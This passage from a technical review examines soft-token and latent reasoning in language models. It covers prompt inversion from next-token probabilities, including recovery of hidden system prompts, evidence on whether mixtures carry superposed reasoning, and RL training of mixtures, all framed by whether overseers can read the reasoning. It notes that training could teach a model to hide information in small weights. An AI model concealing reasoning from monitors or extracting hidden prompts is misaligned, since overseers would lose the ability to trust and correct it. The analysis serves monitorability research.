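| A ten-token mixture | Any ten tokens, with 8 bits for each free weight | About 220 bits |
| The hidden state | 5,120 numbers of 16 bits, in any combination | About 82,000 bits |

Choosing the mixture's ten tokens from 150,000 takes 150 bits. Only nine of the weights are free, because all ten must sum to one, and at 8 bits each they add 72 bits. The true total is about 20 bits lower, since many combinations of nine weights would sum to more than one.

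A ten-token mixture could thus carry about as much information as 13 ordinary tokens, and a hidden state could carry several hundred times as much as the mixture. The figures for the token, the mixture and the hidden state are all upper limits. To reach the mixture's limit, a model would have to produce every set of ten tokens with every combination of weights, and a later step would have to tell them all apart. A model that is 99.9% sure of the next token falls far short of that limit.

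Without a filter, the mixed embedding could in principle respond to every direction of the hidden state, but rounding can erase the effect of small weights. Many models store their vectors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of 1/256, or about 0.004. Suppose that at one position in the vector Paris has 0.75 and Lyon has −0.5, and that the mixture is 99.9% Paris and 0.1% Lyon. The exact average is 0.74875, which rounds to 0.75, the same value as Paris alone. Across 5,120 positions, even a weight of 0.00001 will change a few of the rounded values, because some averages lie very close to a rounding boundary. A weight of one in a billion would almost always have no effect.

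Rounding affects the soft token itself much less, because it lists each probability separately. Floating-point formats store 0.00001 with about the same relative precision as 0.9. A saved list of probabilities therefore still includes the unlikely tokens, even when averaging has erased them from the vector.

### Recovering prompts from probabilities

Those unlikely tokens can reveal a lot, as research on language model inversion shows. Many companies put a hidden prompt before the user's text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether someone could reconstruct such a prompt from the model's probabilities for a single next token.

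Researchers ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and trained a second model to recover each prompt from Llama-2's next-token probabilities. The second model, a version of Google's T5 with 222 million parameters, takes the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities, splits them into 42 segments and processes each as if it were a word. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59.

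Many of the failures kept the form of the prompt but lost the names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as a question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a separate test on prompts with personal details, the inverter got countries right in 76% to 87% of cases, but surnames in fewer than 2%.

A distribution also revealed much more about the prompt than generated text did. On the chat version of Llama-2, an inverter using the model's text output scored 25.6 and recovered no prompts exactly, while one using its probabilities scored 58.3 and recovered 23.4% of them exactly.

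To find out where the information was, Morris and colleagues trained smaller inverters on only the most probable tokens.

| Probabilities given to the inverter | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.6 |
| Top 10 | 4.6 |
| Top 100 | 8.0 |
| Top 1,000 | 21.4 |
| Top 10,000 | 30.7 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 |

The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, yet dropping the rest cut the score by almost half. Keeping ten tokens was no more useful than keeping one. A filter like Soft Thinking's, which keeps at most 15, would remove nearly everything this inverter could use. Numerical precision mattered far less. Storing the probabilities in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the score by only about one point.

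Nazir and colleagues improved on these results with the log ratios described above. With one generation step, their inverter did about as well on Llama-2 7B as the original, though its input had only about as many numbers as the hidden state. They then gave it the distributions from many consecutive steps. For Llama 2 Chat, exact recoveries rose from 24% with one step to 51% with 64 steps. On a separate set of coding prompts, they reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the figure was 33% with 32 steps. Hidden system messages, the instructions a developer writes for a chatbot, were much harder to recover, with BLEU scores of only 8 to 11 before further training. Some of the gain from extra steps comes from the model repeating parts of the prompt in its answer, rather than from the information in each distribution.

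Hidden states reveal at least as much. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states. The method recovered 66.9% of them exactly, and 97.5% when it tried more candidate tokens. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *PTP* (2026) both reconstruct prompts from a model's output text alone, without using probabilities, which many services don't provide.

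### Present, but not necessarily used

Inversion results show what information a distribution contains, but a separate network had to learn to extract it. These results don't show that a soft-token model reads its own prompt out of its mixtures. This would be unnecessary, because every later position can still attend to the prompt directly.

That extraction takes a lot of training data. Morris and colleagues trained their inverter on more than two million prompts. When Ye and colleagues tested the same method with 15,000 training prompts from each of eight datasets, it recovered only 0.05% of prompts exactly, although their prompts also differed from those Morris and colleagues used.

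The inverter also has a better input than the model's next step, because it uses the logarithms of the probabilities, and doubling any token's probability raises its logarithm by the same amount. A probability of 0.000001 has a logarithm of −13.8, and doubling it adds 0.69, as does going from 40% to 80%. In the mixed embedding, a token with that tiny probability contributes only a millionth of its embedding, and doubling its probability adds only another millionth. A trained inverter can therefore identify a prompt from a distribution that affects the next step almost exactly as its top token alone would.

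Finding out what the next step uses takes experiments on the model itself, which "What existing models take from a mixture" covers.

### When the nearest word is misleading

Earlier research on trained input vectors gives some reason to distrust word-based readings. In prompt tuning, researchers keep a model's weights fixed and train a few vectors that go before each input to make the model perform a task. These vectors don't correspond to any text, and an obvious way to interpret them is to find the token whose embedding is closest to each one.

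In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can go wrong. They trained vectors for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The training rewarded accuracy and penalised the vectors' distance from the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

For most tasks, the closest tokens reproduced at least 94% of the unrelated text, while accuracy dropped by no more than about 2% compared with vectors trained without the penalty. On film reviews, for example, the closest tokens had a 98% overlap with texts that had nothing to do with sentiment, and the vectors still gave 91.9% accuracy in classifying sentiment, compared with 92.4% without the penalty. Longer prompts and larger models made it easier to match unrelated text while preserving accuracy. With only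 four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, found a different failure of nearest-token lookup. The researchers trained ten vectors for each of four arithmetic tasks on a small Qwen model. Given two numbers and no instructions, the model then added or multiplied them correctly in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. The closest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean an identical direction), so the lookup could not distinguish addition from multiplication. But when the researchers put the vectors in front of actual numbers and asked the model what the task was, it often described the operation correctly.

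A vector's closest token can preserve some of its usefulness. The same study trained vectors to help a model find objects in images, then replaced each vector with its closest token. On six of eight datasets, the replacements still beat the untrained baseline, keeping about a third of the trained vectors' gain. On the other two, they did worse than the baseline.

Neither failure applies directly to soft tokens. The program has the exact weights of a mixture, whereas the contents of a trained vector can only be guessed from its closest token. Training can also move a vector anywhere in the embedding space, but a mixture that is 95% Paris can lie no further from Paris than 5% of the distance to the farthest other embedding. Finally, Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for vectors that would look like one text and act like another, which Soft Thinking does not do.

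These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on differences too small to change the closest token. An overseer therefore can't assume that a 5% weight on "Lyon" has a 5% effect, or that it has none. If a model were rewarded for correct answers while it reasoned in mixtures, it could in principle learn to use small weights in ways that can't be inferred from the words they belong to.

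## What existing models take from a mixture

Zhang and colleagues hoped that mixtures would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. A model that received a mixture of 67% Paris and 24% Lyon would work out what follows from each city and keep both until later steps decided between them. Researchers call this superposition, meaning that one internal state holds several candidate continuations at the same time. How much a top-token transcript leaves out depends on whether models reason this way.

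### Searching a graph in superposition

The main theoretical support for superposition comes from *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which studies directed graph reachability. In this task, a model is given a set of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must name the one destination that can be reached from the start. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can solve this with D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, roughly the number of links between its two most distant points. The thoughts are raw hidden states, as in Coconut.

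The proof sets the transformer's weights by hand. After c steps, the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

The sum runs over V_c, the set of points within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of points in the set, and u_v is the embedding of point v. Each step extends the set by one link in every direction. The first layer stores both ends of each link at that link's position in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to each link that begins at a point it already contains, and adds the point where the link ends. A final operation removes small amounts of other tokens and gives the remaining points equal weight.

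Suppose there are links from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E. The first thought is A, the second is an equal blend of A, B and C, and the third is an equal blend of all five points, so two steps are enough to find E. A model that reasons in writing names one point at a time, so it might go to B and D first and then have to start again from C.

Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning must be slower. The best known method for transformers of fixed depth needs on the order of n² written tokens for a graph with n points, but a faster one may exist. Unlike Soft Thinking, Zhu and colleagues' construction feeds back hidden states, with no softmax between steps. It also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, which is impossible for 150,000 tokens in 5,120 dimensions. It ends each step by restoring equal weights. Soft Thinking has no such operation,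 and the softmax feedback that Backour analysed tends to increase the weight of whichever branch is ahead.

Training can produce something similar to the construction. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that need three or four steps. With continuous thoults, it solved nearly all of them. With written steps, the same model solved about 75% and a 12-layer version solved 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were most similar to the embeddings of points that a search could have reached by that step, even though training had shown only the one correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines how training leads to this on the same graph problem. Transformers can therefore learn to search in superposition, but a model trained only on ordinary text may do something quite different with a mixture.

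### Soft Thinking stays close to greedy text

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on eight sets of maths, science and programming questions. Their average scores are below, in per cent. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable token.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
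| Greedy decoding | 71.57 | 82.64 | 76.85 |
| Ordinary sampling | 78.50 | 82.35 | 82.99 |
| Plain Soft Thinking | 72.13 | 80.06 | 79.21 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling on all three models. On R1-Distill-Qwen-32B it did about as well as greedy decoding. (The eight scores behind the reported average of 72.13 average 71.50, which is even closer.) It scored 2.6 points below greedy decoding on one of the other models and 2.4 points above it on the other. Wu and colleagues list no setting for Cold Stop, which may partly explain why they found a loss where Zhang and colleagues had reported a gain.

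To find out what the model took from each mixture, they recorded QwQ-32B's soft tokens over nearly a million reasoning steps on AIME problems. At each step they computed the model's next prediction three times: from the mixture, from its top token alone and from its second token alone. They compared the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

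where KL(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m) measures how far distribution P is from M. The result is 0 if the two predictions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. Divergences between the mixture and the top token were concentrated around zero, while those between the mixture and the second token were often near the maximum.

This pattern isn't decisive, because a model that preserved mixtures perfectly would also produce it if most of its mixtures were lopsided. If two tokens led to entirely different next words, and the model blended the two predictions in exactly the proportions of the mixture, the divergences would be as follows.

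| Mixture | From the top token's prediction | From the second token's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 96/4 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 60/40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On average, QwQ-32B's mixtures have about the same entropy as a 96/4 split between two tokens. At that split, even perfect blending would give almost the same prediction as the top token alone. The million steps therefore show that the second token rarely matters in practice, but not whether it would matter if it had more weight.

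Wu and colleagues addressed this with the logit lens. They picked steps at which the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions, and fed the model a mixture of the two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they took the lens's ten most likely tokens and counted how many of the five most likely tokens from each single-token run were among them. Both counts rose in the first two or three layers. The first token's count then climbed to five, while the second's fell, though not to zero, because the two lists of five shared some tokens. The top ten had room for both lists, so a model that blended its predictions 60/40 would normally have kept the second token's leading candidates to the end.

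If the top token decides each prediction, Soft Thinking should write almost the same text as greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues joined the top tokens from Soft Thinking runs into transcripts and measured their overlap with the greedy text using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The transcripts overlapped with the greedy text much more than sampled text did, though the overlap shrank as the reasoning got longer. Wu and colleagues use the term "Greedy Pitfall" for this tendency to follow the model's most confident path, with the alternatives usually dropping out at the next step. Fu and Luo designed SeLaR's push away from the top token to counter the same tendency.

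### Putting randomness back

Stochastic Soft Thinking, the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, randomises the weights at each step before the program computes the mixed embedding. Their best version uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ)

Here π_i is the model's probability for token i, and y_i is that token's new weight. The noise g_i is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate it as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The temperature τ again controls how concentrated the weights are, and Wu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

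If the noise for Paris, Lyon and Rome is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, their weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.37, 0.63 and 0.002, so Lyon now has the largest weight. Over many draws, this would happen 24% of the time, because Gumbel noise gives each token the largest weight with exactly its original probability. The top token of a noisy mixture is therefore an ordinary random sample.

With this noise, the published averages rise to 79.55 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 83.04 for QwQ-32B and 83.41 for Skywork-OR1-32B, all above ordinary sampling. The averages for QwQ and Skywork don't match the eight scores listed beside them, which average 83.63 and 84.62. The mismatch may come from GPQA Diamond, where both models score 67.67%, about five points above sampling. Without that test, all three models gain between 0.7 and 1.1 points over sampling.

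Ordinary sampling thus gives most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking, as one would expect if the model mainly follows the top token. The noise turns that token into a random sample, and the rest of the mixture adds about a point. Some of that point may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues tried seven values of τ. They also drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on two of the three models. Dirichlet weights that vary enough from draw to draw tend to fall almost entirely on one token, so little of the mixture remains.

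They also let smaller Qwen2.5 base models try each MATH500 problem up to 32 times. The models solved more problems with noisy mixtures than with ordinary sampling at every number of attempts tested, which makes the method attractive for reinforcement learning (see "Training models to reason with mixtures").

As with SeLaR, an overseer has to save the final weights. A log of only the model's probabilities would show "Paris" at a step where the model received mostly "Lyon".

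### Swapping a mixture for its top token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition inside QwQ-32B. They gave it the 500 problems of MATH500 twice, once with Soft Thinking and once with greedy decoding. They applied the logit lens at five layers every 50 steps and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Entropy was almost the same in both runs, high in the early and middle layers and almost zero at the last. It should have stayed higher with Soft Thinking if the mixtures had kept several possibilities open.

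Those two runs could have contained different text, so the next test changed only one step. Every 50 steps of a Soft Thinking run, the model received either the mixture or its top token, with all earlier mixtures left in place. The resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The average KL divergence between the lens readings was at most about 0.1 and fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers. A 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama gave similar results.

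These averages also come mostly from mixtures in which one token has nearly all the weight. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, a 96/4 blend has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first before any layer processes it. The figure of 0.996 therefore reflects QwQ-32B's usual confidence more than how it processes a more even mixture.

The model was much less certain at some steps. The mixing entropy had a standard deviation of 0.34 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms), nearly twice its average of 0.18. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined individual steps in five problems and found that the model was mostly uncertain between prepositions or punctuation marks, rather than between quantities or plans. An overseer doesn't need to know that the model was uncertain between two kinds of bracket.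 But five problems are a small sample, and small words can matter in mathematics, as in the difference between reducing a price by 20 and reducing it to 20.

Both tests were repeated with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens to remove the effect of lopsided weights. The hidden states in the middle layers were still close to those for the top token alone. An equal blend doesn't indicate which token was most likely, so the model presumably recovered that from the earlier text.

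Weighting the top three tokens equally, rather than by probability, lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH500 from 96.8% to 94.0% and raised its average reasoning length from 4,056 tokens to 5,388. The less probable tokens therefore had some effect, though here they seem to have acted mainly as noise.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace the collapse to pretraining. They fed equal mixtures of random tokens to successive training snapshots of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and its predictions became steadily more confident. The same architecture with random weights spread its predictions almost evenly. The comparison with random weights is weak evidence, because an untrained model also spreads its predictions evenly after ordinary tokens. Backour's comparison of trained and untrained models is more informative, because it measured where a blend ended up between its two components.

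### When latent steps matter

In the same study, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA using Coconut's method, which trains models with continuous thoughts. The four models scored between 93.3% and 100%. When the researchers removed every latent step and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, the scores fell by at most one point.

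Readings of the hidden states suggest why. In the fine-tuned Coconut version of GPT-2, the final answer was the likeliest category from the first reasoning position onwards. In a version trained on written steps, the correct next category was likeliest at each step, and the final answer became likeliest only at the end. The Coconut model seems to have found the answer in a single pass over the question and then copied it through the remaining positions. Hao and colleagues had interpreted the probabilities after each continuous thought as signs of a search, but the model may have produced those probabilities without needing them to find the answer.

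Models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them. Its latent states gave the most probability to the correct next point but a substantial share to neighbouring points that led nowhere, as one would expect partway through a search. The pattern also appeared in models that had first learned to write out their steps.

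The drop to 13.8% somewhat overstates the effect, since accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9% on average over three training runs. Both 13.8% and 30.9% are below the 50% expected from a random choice between the two destinations, so the model was not simply guessing. Training had taught it to name the point i links away after i latent steps, so without any latent steps it may have named a nearer point instead of a destination.

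In another series of runs, width mattered more than depth. Two-layer models scored 96.7% with embeddings of 768 numbers but 64.9% with embeddings of 64, and a narrow model with 12 layers reached only 68.3%. This fits the construction of Zhu and colleagues, in which each point needs its own direction in the embedding space.

All these models fed back hidden states, so they are only indirect evidence about soft tokens. They do show that two models with the same kind of latent step can differ in whether they use it at all, depending on how they were trained.

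### What a top-token transcript leaves out

For models that have never trained on mixtures, the evidence suggests that a transcript of the top token at each step leaves out little that the next step uses. At most steps the mixture is nearly all one token, and at many of the others the model responds much as if it were. An overseer could therefore read a plain Soft Thinking run almost like an ordinary chain of thought, with the usual doubts about whether written reasoning is complete.

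Uncertain steps need to be measured separately because an average over all steps can hide them. Backour used 1,000 questions with blended words, such as whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. On the same scale as before, where 1 is perfect preservation, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.82 after the first layer, 0.51 a quarter of the way up and 0.33 at the end. This agrees with the 0.6/0.4 test, in which both tokens were visible in the early layers before one became dominant. The final score was still above zero, so the second word kept some influence on this model, though it probably has less on larger ones.

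Older models seem to blend more smoothly. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 whether the result was red. As the share of bananas grew, the answer moved gradually from yes to no. When they asked for the most common colour of a mixture partway between the two fruits, the model answered green. Gemma 1 and Mistral did the same. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models treat the space between two words as containing concepts of its own.

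A simpler explanation may be that mixing two words averages the scores each would give the possible next words. Suppose that "apples" gives red 60%, green 30% and yellow 2%, and that "bananas" gives yellow 70%, green 20% and red 1%. As in the path-sum argument, averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of each colour's two probabilities, which before rescaling is 0.24 for green, 0.12 for yellow and 0.08 for red. Green comes out highest because both words give it a substantial probability. On either explanation, someone who read only "apples" in the transcript would not have expected green.

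A lesser token's effect could also be too small to notice in any one prediction but add up over thousands. If each of 6,000 predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the total would be 6 nats, making a typical text about 400 times more likely under one set of predictions than under the other. The swap test of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues could not detect this build-up because it replaced one mixture at a time and kept all the earlier ones. The shrinking overlap between Soft Thinking's transcript and greedy text might be a sign of it.

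But long texts also diverge for reasons unrelated to mixtures. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, on the same questions under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Computers round the results of additions, and the order of the additions depends on the set-up, so the probabilities differed slightly. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two texts differed from that word on.

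In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation of its response length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero on that test. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also points to rounding as the cause. Repeated runs of a small Llama-style model in one 16-bit format gave identical text, but switching to another 16-bit format changed it.

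A soft trace that differs from greedy text is therefore not in itself evidence of hidden content. When a lower-weighted token changes a close choice, the transcript still shows the result, such as "have" instead of "know", but not the reason for it. That omission matters little if the lower-weighted tokens act like rounding errors, which push in no consistent direction. It would matter a great deal if they kept pushing the same way, and training could teach a model to make them do so.

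Training can also change what the weights mean. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains each latent state to represent a whole stretch of written reasoning, so that the output layer and softmax turn the state into a list of the stretch's tokens, weighted by position. If each weight is half the one before, "5+3=8" becomes 5 at 52%, + at 26%, 3 at 13%, = at 6% and 8 at 3%. If a token occurs twice, its weights add up, and a reader can still work out both positions because no two sets of positions have the same total. Across 32 combinations of model, training data and maths test, MUX scored higher than the other latent-reasoning methods in the comparison.

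Such a list has the same form as a soft token, but its percentages encode word order instead of probability. Here 5 has the largest weight because it comes first in a sum, and the result, 8, has the smallest because it comes last. A top-token transcript would contain only "5". A reader who knew the scheme could recover the whole sum from the full list, as long as the model had learned its targets accurately. Someone who took the percentages for probabilities would wrongly conclude that the model gave 5 a fairly high probability and 8 almost none. MUX feeds back hidden states and uses the lists only in training, but a soft token could hold the same list.

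## Training models to reason with mixtures

MUX defines in advance what its weights mean, so a reader who knows the scheme can decode them. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train most reasoning models, provides no such scheme, because it rewards correct final answers without specifying what the steps before them should mean. Between September 2025 and August 2026, five research groups published ways to train mixtures with reinforcement learning. They first had to add the randomness that this training needs and that Soft Thinking lacks.

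### Why reward needs randomness

During training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Training then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely and every step of the others less likely.

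This only works if the attempts differ and the program can calculate how likely the model was to produce each one. Discrete decoding meets both conditions, because sampling makes the texts diverge and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With Soft Thinking, every attempt goes through the same mixtures, so although the final answers may still vary, they can't be used to prefer one line of reasoning to another.

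Butt and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no randomness. Each mixture depends smoothly on the ones before it, so a program could work back through the whole chain to calculate how each of the model's parameters affects the answer. Coconut is trained this way, but the program has to keep every intermediate result in memory, which helped limit Coconut to six continuous thoughts.

### Noise on the mixed embedding

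Butt and colleagues instead add random noise to the mixed embedding before it enters the model:

ẽ′ = Σ p_k e_k + σz

Here z is a vector of independent random numbers from the normal distribution, and σ makes the noise about a third as large as a typical embedding. The log-likelihood of the noisy vector depends on its distance from the noise-free mixture ẽ:

log π(ẽ′) = −‖ẽ′ − ẽ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

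Suppose noise moves the toy mixture from (0.67, 0.24) to (0.87, 0.44). Training then pulls the model's own mixture at this step towards the noisy vector if the attempt succeeds, and pushes it away if the attempt fails. The model cannot produce (0.87, 0.44) itself, because that point lies outside the triangle of Paris, Lyon and Rome. The closest it can get is about (0.72, 0.28), which has a little more Paris and Lyon than the original mixture and no Rome.

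The experiments used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version mixes tokens at a temperature of 0.5. Another lowers the temperature almost to zero, so that the input is a single token's embedding plus noise. These are the smaller Llama's percentage scores on MATH-500 after training on similar problems. All four versions wrote ordinary tokens during the test.

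| Training | One attempt, always the top token | At least one of 32 sampled attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| Single tokens plus noise | 48.5 | 81.5 |
| Mixtures plus noise | 44.5 | 82.2 |

Across all the models and tests, the three kinds of training gave broadly similar results at one attempt. With 32 attempts, training with noise usually did better, mainly because ordinary training lost some of the variety that the untrained model had. At a sampling temperature of 1, that variety also made single attempts less accurate. They were correct 47.8% of the time after ordinary training and 38.9% after training on mixtures.

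The best scores generally came from training on noisy inputs and then decoding ordinary tokens. For example, after training on GSM8K with mixtures, the smaller Llama scored 77.2% on that test when decoding ordinary tokens and 74.5% when decoding mixtures. Someone overseeing a model deployed this way could read an ordinary chain of thought.

If a developer kept the mixtures and the noise, an exact log would have to include both the soft token and the noise at each step. A random number generator produces the noise independently of the model, so the noise can't contain a message from the model, although it may affect later steps.

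### Noise on the probabilities

Zheng and colleagues object that Gaussian noise almost surely produces a vector that no top-k mixture could match. They also argue that, because different soft tokens can share a vector, it is impossible to determine during training which probabilities contributed to a success.

The training rule is still valid when the noisy vectors leave the space of mixtures, because the likelihood formula applies to vectors. Its gradient credits each token according to how closely the token's embedding lines up with the noise. Noise at right angles to all the candidate embeddings gives no credit to any of them, yet it can still change the answer. This makes learning less efficient, and experiments are needed to show how much that matters.

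SofT-GRPO, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, adds Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, as Wu and colleagues did without training. The input is then always a true mixture. The program saves each token's noisy score, g_i = log p_i + ε_i. After the model has changed, it works out what noise the new probabilities would have needed to give the same scores, and calculates how likely that noise was:

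log π(g) = Σ [−(g_i − log p_i) − exp(−(g_i − log p_i))]

When an attempt succeeds, training pushes each token's log probability in proportion to 1 − exp(−ε_i) at the start of an update, where ε_i is the token's noise. If the noise for Paris, Lyon and Rome was 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the pushes are 0.18, 0.78 and −0.35. Training therefore favours Lyon strongly and Paris slightly, and disfavours Rome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the sampled token gets a direct push.

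The mixtures are usually close to a single token. SofT-GRPO keeps at most five candidates and sets the Gumbel temperature to 0.1, while Wu and colleagues used 0.5. In the example, the lower temperature changes the weights from 63% Lyon and 37% Paris to 94% and 6%. Even when two tokens are equally likely, a temperature of 0.1 puts the larger weight above 90% in 89% of draws. Zheng and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0.25, which lowers that share of draws to 73%, and in a separate run they removed the top-p filter. Training collapsed in both runs, and they attribute this to mixtures that the model could no longer process.

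The table gives average scores on five maths tests, in per cent. The ordinary model writes tokens and the SofT-GRPO model reasons in mixtures.

| | Ordinary, 1 attempt | SofT-GRPO, 1 attempt | Ordinary, 32 attempts | SofT-GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.60 | 32.83 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

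With one attempt per problem, the differences between SofT-GRPO and ordinary training are negligible. With 32 attempts, SofT-GRPO scores about two points higher, though two of the five tests have only 30 problems each. Zheng and colleagues checked the smallest model using 1,024 attempts per problem and found that SofT-GRPO's advantage at 32 attempts was statistically significant on AMC23 (p = 0.022) but not on AIME 2024 (p = 0.13). SofT-GRPO took two to three times as long as ordinary training.

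They also compare their Llama's 47.2% on MATH-500 with the 41.3% that the Gaussian method's model scored when decoding with noisy mixtures. That model reached 44.7% with ordinary tokens, even though Butt and colleagues limited its reasoning to 512 tokens, compared with 32,768 for SofT-GRPO. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which kind of noise is better.

A reader can reconstruct everything that enters a SofT-GRPO model from a log of the tokens mixed at each step, at most five, and their weights after noise is added. Ordinary training drove the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter model almost to zero, while with SofT-GRPO entropy stayed level or rose, so there may be more to read in these mixtures than after ordinary training.

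### Averages of a few sampled tokens

Another way to make attempts differ is to sample several tokens and average their embeddings. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) tests two versions of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first samples different tokens, usually two, and weights them by their probabilities. If it draws Paris and Lyon, the mixture is 74% Paris and 26% Lyon; if it draws Lyon and Rome, the mixture is 73% Lyon and 27% Rome. The second takes the most probable tokens and draws random weights for them from a Dirichlet distribution based on their probabilities.

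They trained the model separately on ten kinds of puzzle, and the results varied widely. The table shows the results for five kinds, in per cent, with ten attempts per problem during training.

| Puzzle | Sampled tokens | Random weights | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 73.8 | 57.5 | 43.6 |
| Family relationships | 55.7 | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Graph colouring | 23.2 | 36.1 | 25.2 |
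| Number sequences | 50.7 | 38.9 | 61.0 |
| Self-reference | 16.2 | 24.5 | 30.4 |

The average doesn't show how much results varied between runs. For graph colouring with sampled tokens, the standard deviation over three runs was 14 points. Jain and Rappazzo also left out puzzles on which neither their method nor ordinary training made progress. On standard maths tests, their method gained only one or two points. They suspect that mixtures hurt on number sequences and self-reference because those puzzles need exact steps.

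Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, draw three tokens independently, so the same token can come up more than once. If the model gives one token a probability of 99%, all three draws agree 97% of the time and the input is an ordinary embedding. At an uncertain step, the draws differ and the input is a mixture. Because the draws are independent, the probability of a whole line of reasoning is exact and simple to compute:

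log π = Σ_i Σ_j log p(k_ij)

where k_ij is the j-th token drawn at step i. Jain and Rappazzo had to approximate the equivalent quantity, because drawing tokens without replacement means adding up every order in which they could have come.

On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, most of the benefit came before any training. These are averages over six maths tests, in per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
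|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Three-token mixtures | 40.5 | 41.6 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Tang and colleagues found that raising the limit to 5,120 increased the untrained model's score with ordinary tokens from 35.8% to 39.6%. Under the shorter limit, it scored 71.6% on MATH-500, while Zheng and colleagues measured 93.6% for the same model with a limit of 32,768. Many attempts evidently ran out of tokens, which favours methods that reason more briefly.

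Averages of sampled tokens are the easiest kind of mixture to log. Multiplex Thinking by default weights the drawn tokens by their probabilities, but Tang and colleagues found that weighting the three draws equally worked about as well, with an average of 41.3%. A log then needs only three token numbers per step, or about 49 bits if their order doesn't matter. A reader sees every word that went into the input and has no finely graded weights to interpret.

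### Reasoning without the vocabulary

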